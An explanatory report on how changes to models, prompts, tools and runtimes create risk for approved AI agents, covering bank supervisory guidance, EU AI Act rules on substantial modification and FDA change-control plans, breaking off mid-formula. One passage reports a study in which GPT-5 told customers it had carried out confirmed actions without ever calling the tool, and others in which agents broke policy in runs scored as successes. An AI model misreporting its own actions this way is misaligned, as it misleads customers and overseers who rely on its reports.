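# Model risk management for AI agents: how changes to models, prompts, policies and runtimes create risk after approval

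## What model risk management covers, and what an acting model adds

Model risk management is the practice of testing a model before an organisation relies on it, having independent experts challenge it, and monitoring it for as long as it is in use. Banks developed most of the discipline for the statistical models they use to grant credit, price loans and estimate losses. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong model, or on a sound model used wrongly.

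Organisations now also run AI agents, systems in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) plans steps and acts through software tools. An agent can look up an account, write to a customer or pay out money, within the permissions a person or organisation has given it. Its owner may approve it after careful tests and then change one line of its instructions, or the supplier may change the language model. The approval stays on file either way, and it is hard to know whether it still describes the agent that is running.

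### The life cycle of a model

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives one of the fuller accounts of the model life cycle. Under the guideline, which takes effect in May 2027, an institution first has to find out which models it has by surveying its departments. It then rates each model's risk and enters every model with more than negligible risk in an inventory. Each entry records the model's version, owner, reviewer, data sources, dependencies, known limitations, approved uses and next review date. The risk rating determines how often reviewers return to the model, how much documentation it needs and how senior its approver must be.

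Next, during development, the developers state what the model is for, choose data and a method, test the result and write down their assumptions. In validation, people who did not build the model assess whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validators in banks reconcile the specification with the code, probe the boundaries of what the model can handle, test the analyses of its outcomes and write up findings, according to *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026). For a credit model, an analysis of outcomes might compare a predicted default rate of 2% for a group of borrowers with the rate at which they defaulted.

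Effective challenge keeps model risk management from becoming paperwork. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 text and excludes AI agents from its scope, uses the term for critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to force changes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists incentive instead of independence, and treats the exercise as worthless if any one of the three is missing. That seems right, since a validator who reports to the head of lending may spot every flaw in a loan model and still be unable to stop its launch.

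After approval, the institution monitors the model against thresholds it set beforehand. OSFI also lists events that should prompt a new review: a change to the algorithm, its parameters or its supporting components, a breach of a performance threshold, a significant change in the data, or a scheduled review date. These events are change triggers, and repeating some or all of the validation in response is revalidation. When the institution retires a model, it warns users, keeps the model for a while as a benchmark or fallback, and watches for effects on anything that depended on the model's output.

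### From a credit score to a refund agent

A credit scoring model suits this life cycle well. It takes in a person's debts, income and payment history and returns a number, and the same inputs always give the same number. A person or a separate rule then decides what to do with that number. Validators can run the model on thousands of past applicants and compare its predictions with what happened.

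Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date against the shop's rules, and then refunds the customer's card, offers store credit or passes the case to a supervisor. It may refund up to $200 on its own. Its output is a payment, which has already left the shop's account by the time anyone reviews it. The same complaint can also lead to different steps. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out that chance enters at every step of a language model's reasoning, so two runs from identical instructions can call different tools in a different order.

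What the shop has approved is therefore a configuration, meaning the exact combination of parts on which the agent runs:

- The model version is the particular release of the language model.
- The prompt is the standing text of instructions that the model receives with every case.
- The tools are the functions the agent can call, here order lookup, card refund, store credit, messages and escalation to a supervisor.
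- Memory is what the agent keeps from earlier contacts, such as a note that this customer had a refund in March.
- The policy is the set of rules on what the agent may do. A rule can be a sentence in the prompt, or a check in the payment software that rejects any refund above $200.
- The runtime, or harness, is the software around the model. It keeps the history of the case, calls the tools, and pauses the work while a supervisor considers a request.

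*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists new credentials, along with a new model or additional tools, as events that change an agent's risk. If the refund tool's login gains access to a sister company's accounts, the agent can reach much more money even though the tool's name hasn't changed.

Suppose the shop moves to a new model version. The old version always searched for earlier refunds before it paid, so nobody had needed to write that step down. The new version skips the search when the customer attaches a photograph of the damage.

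Or suppose someone changes a line of the prompt from "Offer store credit before a card refund" to "Settle the complaint in as few messages as possible". Offering store credit takes another message because the customer has to agree to it, so the agent starts refunding cards straight away. Edits like this cause trouble in practice. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose team replaced a structured instruction with a looser one. The quality of the agent's inputs at the account-lookup step fell significantly, the errors spread to later steps, and the team reverted the edit within hours.

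Even lowering the refund limit, which looks like the safe change of the four, can create risk. Suppose the shop cuts it from $200 to $100. If the shop changes only the prompt, the payment software will still accept a $180 refund, so the limit holds only when the model follows the prompt. If it changes the software check instead, the agent cannot pay $180 at once, but it might send two payments of $90. The shop also has to decide which limit applies to refunds already in progress, such as a $150 refund that began yesterday under the old limit and is waiting for the warehouse to confirm the return.

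The last change is to the way the runtime trims history. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so the runtime has to shorten long cases. For example, a runtime that used to send the full record of payments with every step might now send a summary of everything but the latest messages. If the summary omits a refund that went through an hour ago, the agent may pay it again, even though the model, the prompt and the limit haven't changed since approval.

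*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a written policy for each agent that sorts its actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In the paper's hospital example, an agent may read charts, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order. A model upgrade must pass tests at the boundaries between these tiers and at the points of escalation, as well as the usual accuracy tests. Accuracy tests alone would have missed most of what went wrong in the shop. The proposal rests on worked examples and the advice of two practitioners, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works in a running hospital.

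### Five behaviours that validation has to cover

Validation of an agent has to cover at least five behaviours, whereas validation of a scoring model can concentrate on the score. This applies whether the organisation approves the agent as a whole or, as one proposal suggests, approves each capability separately.

| Behaviour | Working definition | An observable measure for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
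| Planning | Which steps the agent takes, and in what order | Share of paid cases in which the order lookup and the search for earlier refunds both come before the payment |
| Delegation | What work the agent hands to another agent or a person, with what information and permission | Share of hand-offs that include the order number, the amount and the limit in force |
| Authority transitions | What the agent does at the points where its permission begins, widens, narrows, passes to another agent or ends | Number of orders whose total refund exceeds the limit in force at payment and has no recorded approval |
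| Tool selection | Which tool the agent calls for a step, and with what inputs | Shares of card refunds, store credits and escalations over a fixed set of test requests |
| Accepted outcomes | Which results the organisation treats as complete and acts on | Share of cases with the status "refunded" for which the payment records hold exactly one payment of the correct amount |

These are working definitions, and neither the Canadian nor the American guidance has an equivalent list. The behaviours also overlap. Issuing two refunds of $90 instead of one of $180 involves planning as much as authority, so the measure in the third row adds up the refunds on an order.

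All five measures need a trace, the stored record of one run's steps, tool calls and approvals. A transcript of the conversation is not enough, because it does not show which limit was in force when the money moved and can be wrong about whether the money moved at all. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, repeatedly committed in its messages to an action the customer had confirmed but never issued the tool call, so anyone who read only the messages would have accepted the outcome.

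Even an error that is visible in the messages is easy to miss. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) examines a test case in which a customer wanted to cancel one item, a hose, and keep the rest of the order. The shop's policy allowed customers to cancel only whole orders, but the agent asked the customer to confirm that it should cancel the hose. Two automated evaluators reviewed the run. One found this error, while the other pointed to an unrelated breach of policy.

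### Why average quality can stay level

An average score for final results doesn't measure the steps the agent took, and rare cases barely affect it. For example, the model version that skips the search for earlier refunds might do so in 40% of cases, while 2% of requests come from customers who have already been refunded. If it skips the search equally often for these customers, wrong payments rise by 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points. If the agent gets 90% of cases right and the shop grades a sample of 500, the standard error of the average is about 1.3 points, so the shop would probably not notice the change. Counting searches directly would show a fall from 100% of cases to 60%.

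Cao and colleagues measured how often agents reach the right outcome but fail in other ways. They ran three models from 2025, all since superseded, on a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customers, with four trials of each task. The benchmark's score depends mainly on whether the agent reached the right end state. The researchers also had a language model judge each run on six further points, including whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly and reported data accurately. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed on at least one of these points. The researchers checked all 131 such cases in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

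| Retail tasks | Success rate | Success rate with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |

If a company replaced Kimi with Mistral, its headline figure would rise by seven points while the share of cases handled properly would fall by eleven. The third column is not a rate of serious failures, since the test counts a misdescribed rule the same as a forbidden payment. Even so, the two measures rank the models in opposite order, and a validator who looked only at the second column would have recommended the swap.

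Older kinds of models have the same problem. *Alteron* (2026) compared successive versions of text classifiers on inputs altered in ways that should not affect the decision. It flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, including some where the newer version was better overall.

A simple remedy is to compare the versions request by request. *RADE* (2026) defines a drift statistic for this purpose:

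D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request, and g gives the type of outcome that a version chooses, such as answer, abstain, escalate or authorise. Suppose each version of the refund agent escalates 40 of the same 1,000 requests and pays the rest, but the two sets of 40 do not overlap. The totals are identical, but the versions differ on 80 requests, so D is 8%. Those 80 requests are the ones to inspect. A nonzero D need not mean that anything is worse. *RADE* also acknowledges that D misses a change of content within one type, such as a refund of $80 where $60 was due.

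An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so the shop should first run the old configuration twice on the same requests. If the two runs differ on 5% of requests, an 8% difference between versions is much weaker evidence of drift than it first appeared. Only a change larger than this ordinary variation counts as behavioural drift.

### How an inventory entry goes out of date

The institution has to know when to run the comparison. Most change triggers in model risk management begin with an event that somebody notices. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that, for agents, several fields of the inventory can become false without such an event. The agent's purpose shifts if someone edits the prompt outside the change-control process. Its validation status goes stale if the provider updates the underlying model, a decision the institution has no part in. The US Office of the Comptroller of the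 Currency also recognises that one-time validation is weak for agents, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

Most organisations rent their language model over the internet and select it by name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about the models behind such names. All nine offer versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An organisation that listed "deepseek-chat" in its inventory would have had a correct entry throughout, but the entry would not have shown that the model had changed. Even with a dated version, users have to trust the provider, because at none of the nine could an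 outsider confirm that the model in service was the one in the published safety evaluation. Such confirmation is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) examined how often models change behind a fixed name. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words or word fragments, and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of ten providers, or a little under one change per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a change, though two replied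 that they could not share details. A shift is a reason to rerun the refund agent's tests, even before the cause is known.

Some of the evidence for silent change is weaker than it looks. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites GPT-4 as a case of drift without a version change, because the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the comparison used explicitly different versions, so a careful inventory would have caught the change. *Test Before You Deploy* also gives a better example, which Anthropic described in 2025. Three bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model, and one misrouted up to 16% of requests, while customers kept calling the same interface.

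Narayanan and Nagaraj would replace the periodic inventory with a version-controlled file that holds the model's identifier, the list of tools and a digital fingerprint of the prompt. They would also query the provider regularly for version changes. This should catch the edited prompt line. It would not catch a change that the provider makes without changing the identifier, so the shop also has to test the model's behaviour. Chishti and colleagues suggest testing each category of risk separately, with a threshold for each that a model must meet before the organisation adopts it. In their small trial, of 25 prompts with three to five runs each, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider but concede that ordinary randomness can produce such a result.

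## Bank supervisors' guidance, from 2011 to the OCC's 2026 framework for AI agents

For fifteen years, American banks relied mainly on one document to decide when to retest a changed model. The Federal Reserve issued its *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, on 4 April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted the same text. Under the guidance, banks were to validate any material change to an approved model and review the model at least once a year to check that it still worked as intended.

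The OCC began relaxing its approach in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop criticising community banks (those with less than $30 billion in assets) solely for the frequency or scope of their model validation, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). The OCC said this corrected a misreading of its guidance, which did not require these banks to validate models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC also called the change the first step in a wider review for banks of all sizes.

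### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. In its version, Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC (2026) also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

The Federal Reserve text defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules without such theory behind them. A credit score is clearly the output of such a model. The online shop's refund agent would fit the definition poorly even if the agencies had never mentioned AI, because it produces payments and messages rather than quantitative estimates. The software check that limits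 it to $200 is a fixed rule, which the definition excludes.

How closely a bank should oversee a model depends on the model's materiality, which the guidance derives from exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure, for example, by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose requires judgement. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally ranks above one that does neither. The bank then considers materiality alongside the model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is more complex or needs more assumptions.

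Suppose a bank uses the same model of loan defaults to choose who receives a marketing letter and to set reserves against $20 billion of mortgages. The model's inherent risk is the same in both uses, but the reserves warrant far closer oversight. A bank may class a model as immaterial if it keeps monitoring for conditions that would make it material. Those conditions act as a change trigger even when the model itself stays the same, as when a portfolio grows tenfold.

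SR 26-2 is vaguer than its predecessor about changes to the model itself. It drops the explicit instruction to validate material changes, as well as the annual review. It lists the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates, along with the model's purpose, its method and the limits of the data. Banks should still monitor whether a model keeps performing as products, clients and markets change, and consider further analysis when they extend it to a new use. Validation normally comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model before it is validated if the bank limits its use or monitors it more closely.

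Many models come from vendors, who may not disclose their code, data or methods, but the agencies hold that the same principles apply. A bank should learn what it can about the vendor's design and development data, have someone inside or outside the bank validate the product, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. If the bank customises the product, it should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. The bank must then rely on its own monitoring to detect changes the vendor doesn't announce. This is difficult with a rented language model, because most providers disclose little about their updates.

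SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. However, a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy note, points to a more flexible approach to validators' independence, in which the agencies judge validation more by the rigour of the review than by where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

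### The exclusion of AI agents

The third footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance because they are novel and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI stay in scope, so the guidance's dozen pages of principles apply to a machine-learning model that scores loans. For an agent given the same loan files, the bank has only one sentence, which says that its existing risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

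An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that this left bankers to sort out the questions about agents for themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. There must have been very few such lawsuits in 2021, and the growth can't show that better guidance would have prevented any of them. The complaint has stronger support from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who has called for an assessment of whether supervisors' guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

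The reply is that good principles don't depend on the technology. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC prefers to judge the risks of a particular application rather than restrict a bank merely for using something new. On this view, a bank that can manage vendors, operations and legal compliance already has most of what it needs to manage an AI agent.

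Suppose a bank's agent handles disputed card payments and may credit a customer up to $200 while the bank investigates. The provider then moves the bank to a newer language model. If the bank chooses to apply the April guidance on vendor products to the agent, a sensible response is to find out what changed and compare outcomes before and after. Later, someone in IT extends the agent's login to business accounts. The idea of exposure is useful for this change because the agent can now affect more money.

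Finally, a manager rewrites one line of the agent's prompt. One bank might treat the rewrite as a customisation of a vendor's product, which it should document and evaluate, while another might treat it as an everyday instruction and do nothing. Neither bank would be going against the guidance, because it doesn't apply to the agent.

The principles give banks a general direction for agents, but the critics are right that they don't settle where a bank should draw the line. Still, "guess" overstates what banks lost. SR 11-7 also defined models by their quantitative estimates, so it was never a good fit for agents, and SR 26-2 would not have been binding even if it had covered them. After April, banks lacked a common reference for what an examiner might ask.

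The three agencies had said they would soon issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, which would let banks formally raise such problems with them. They had not issued it when Goodwin wrote in May 2026, and it does not appear to have come out since. Steptoe's mid-November summary of the regulatory background lists the April guidance and a September framework from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, but no request for information.

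### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting without the other two agencies, published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Following an executive order of autumn 2026, federal agencies now say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term covers a tool that summarises documents as well as an agent that makes payments. The OCC (2026) directs the framework mainly at generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance excluded.

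Under the framework, examiners should assess how AI changes the risks a bank already manages, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. Its main principle is that controls could be stricter where an agent's failure or misuse could do more harm, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Under SR 26-2, the rules-based agent might not count as a model.

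The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
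| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers from it | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

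The framework also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers, described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). The tiers use two terms for human oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it happens. A human on the loop watches the system as it works and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
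|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent starts; handling of money-laundering alerts; coding help that changes internal code or access to data |
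| 3, moderate | Supports a decision; human in the loop; reversible; limited sensitive data | Document summaries for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; full human control | Internal productivity tools; general coding help; answers to employees' questions |

Examiners weigh seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, whether anyone can explain its output, and where the system came from. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

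That leaves much to judgement. If a bank ran the shop's refund agent, an examiner could put it in Tier 1 because it pays out money on its own, or in Tier 2 because $200 is not a high impact. If a person had to approve each refund, the agent would look more like Tier 3. Coding help appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4, depending on what it can change, so wider permissions alone could move a tool into a higher-risk tier.

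### How the framework treats change

The framework begins with a purpose statement for each use of AI, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes most fully. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the agent is and isn't designed to do, who may call on it, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The OCC suggests that banks state these limits in terms they can test. For example, a bank could replace "handles refunds", which is too vague to test, with "may refund up to $200 to the card used for the purchase, and must escalate anything larger".

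A bank can measure scope drift against an agent's purpose statement. Scope drift is the gradual spread of an agent's use beyond what the bank approved, and it can occur even when the agent's behaviour doesn't change. For example, staff may start forwarding to customers the answers of an agent approved for internal research. The OCC notes that such a change may warrant another review. Examiners may also treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. This is stricter than most accuracy tests, which would pass a correct refund to a card the agent had no permission to use.

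Under several other components, a bank may reassess an agent's risk classification after a material change and revisit privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Internal reports may also include significant changes.

The bank still has to decide which changes are material. The OCC's principle of consequences suggests judging a change by what the agent could do afterwards. By that standard, the shop's one-line prompt edit, which moved customers from store credit to card refunds, deserves more attention than a long rewrite of the agent's greeting. A bank could avoid some disputes by listing in advance which changes need a new assessment. European AI law and US medical-device rules take this approach in their own fields.

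According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC addresses the weakness of one-time validation by saying that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the system changes and how serious a failure would be. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. That would help with the refund agent that stopped searching for earlier payments, because its errors were too few to move the average and outage alarms would miss them while the software kept running normally. The OCC therefore points to safeguards such as rate limits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when its activity crosses a set limit.

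The OCC's framework gives considerable attention to third-party updates. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that a vendor may add AI functions to a product the bank already uses, or replace the underlying model, without any change to the contract. The bank remains accountable even if the vendor rents the model from another company with which the bank has no contract. The framework raises the issues of whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes and whether the bank has the right to test, restrict or stop the service.

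Mayer Brown suggests writing the limits of the agent's authority into the contract and putting any expansion of its access or autonomy through change control. These suggestions are the firm's, not the OCC's. They seem worth adopting, but notice from the vendor helps only with changes the vendor knows about and considers material. The faults that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 were bugs, so no contract could have required Anthropic to announce them beforehand.

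When an agent goes wrong, a bank's response under the framework may include identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each and having someone independent verify that the remedy is complete, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). A bank can do this only if it knows which configuration handled which customer. If a faulty prompt was in service from Monday afternoon to Wednesday morning, the bank needs the exact times of both changes and a trace for each case in between. Otherwise it has to guess which customers were affected or recheck every case from that week.

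### What an examiner can enforce

The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC and the FDIC have also raised the standard for issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA), examiners' main tool, which is a formal finding that the bank has to correct. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that this change leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. The new standard took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework came out.

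Under the new standard, as Crowell & Moring explain it, an examiner can issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. Suppose the manager who rewrote the card-dispute agent's prompt never had it retested. Skipping the retest departs from an illustrative practice, which is not enough by itself to justify an MRA. If the agent then misstates a fee to customers, the bank may have violated consumer protection law, which could justify one. The examiner can also act before anything goes wrong, but only if the untested agent could do enough financial damage to meet the criteria. That would be hard to argue for an agent with a $200 limit unless it handled a very large number of cases.

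Examiners can still raise a concern without issuing an MRA, and banks have reason to prepare for their questions. Reuters reported in October that all three federal agencies were asking banks about their AI controls, according to Crowell & Moring. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC were therefore asking about agents without having published their own framework. The critics' complaint about the April exclusion still applies to the banks those two agencies supervise, although the state supervisors' September framework gives some of them another text to consult.

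### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Canada's Guideline E-23 is more concrete about model changes than either American text because it lists change triggers. Its ordinary definition of a model includes AI. The list includes "supporting components", which a bank could reasonably read to cover an agent's prompt, tools and runtime, although the guideline does not name these. Canadian banks have until May 2027 to prepare.

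The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks in the UK, published SS1/23 in May 2023. The statement has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes qualitative output, so it can cover a system that writes text. Banks sort their models into tiers, which guide how intensively they validate each model and how often they revalidate it. This approach suits a model that changes on the bank's own schedule better than one that a provider can alter between reviews.

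In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore began consulting on draft guidelines specifically for AI. It proposed giving institutions twelve months to comply after it issues the final version. The draft explicitly covers generative AI and AI agents, and the Authority would expect institutions to monitor each system and manage changes to it throughout its life. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions, so they would cover an insurer's claims agent as well as a bank's payment agent.

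## European AI law and US medical-device rules: which changes need a new assessment

American bank guidance mostly leaves each bank to decide which changes to an agent are material. The EU AI Act and the US rules for medical devices let a company settle part of that question before its product goes on sale, by describing the changes it expects to make and including them in the original assessment. The company can then make those changes without a new assessment, but other significant changes require one.

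### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's rules on change apply to high-risk AI systems, which either form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serve a purpose in one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act. These areas include employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An agent that judges whether individuals qualify for a loan would fall under essential services.

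Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The same article defines a substantial modification as a change that meets three conditions:

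- The change comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. That assessment may take less work than the first. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

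The AI Act's wording leaves some doubt about when a change requires a new assessment. Under Article 3, the change has to affect compliance, but *Recital 128* refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. That could include almost any new version of a language model, because a new version may affect accuracy. A recital does not override an article, so Article 3's narrower wording should prevail, but the provider still has to run tests to find out whether compliance has changed.

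Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation. A lending model that updates itself every week from new repayments could qualify, as long as it stays within the limits the provider assessed. An agent built on a rented language model usually doesn't learn this way, because its model stays fixed until the supplier replaces it. The agent's provider would have to argue that it had "foreseen or planned" the replacement under the general definition of a substantial modification.

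Even a planned change to one system can make another perform worse. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to warn when patients deteriorate afterwards. The warning system sets looser alarm thresholds for patients whom the first system rates as low-risk. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. The warning system may now perform worse because its thresholds depend on the old ratings, even though nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

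### When a customer takes on the provider's duties

*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, lists three ways a company can become the provider of a system it did not build. The company can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

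In an example from CERRE, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge current employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the original assessment anticipated all these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and must carry out the new assessment itself. A company that rents a general chat system and builds a tool to rank CVs also becomes a provider, even if it doesn't change the underlying model.

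Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must give its successor technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies an AI model for use in a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines.

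CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider that wants notice of model updates should therefore require it in the written agreement.

### Dates and missing guidance

The July regulation also postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used for the purposes in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for use by public authorities, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A bank might delay moving its credit agent to a safer model version because the move could bring the agent under the full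 rules.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines are not strictly binding, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *AI Act Update*. They do not help a company work out whether a change is substantial. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on modification in June, according to CERRE.

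There is also little guidance on agents. The European Union has added a code for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", to the list that determines which kinds of system an outside assessor may examine, but the code doesn't define when an agent counts as changed. CERRE identifies a harder problem with general-purpose agents. The rule on changed purposes was written for deliberate choices, but these agents may take up a high-risk task, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone having decided to use them for it.

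### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat patients. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the device.

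The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It reissues the FDA's guidance of the same title from December 2024, which works through several hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan has three parts:

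- The description of modifications states what will change. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms.
- The modification protocol states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance, and it may include criteria for going back to the previous version.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control. For this device, an obvious risk is that fewer false alarms come at the cost of missed emergencies.

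The pass mark for missed emergencies takes the form

S_new ≥ S_original − z

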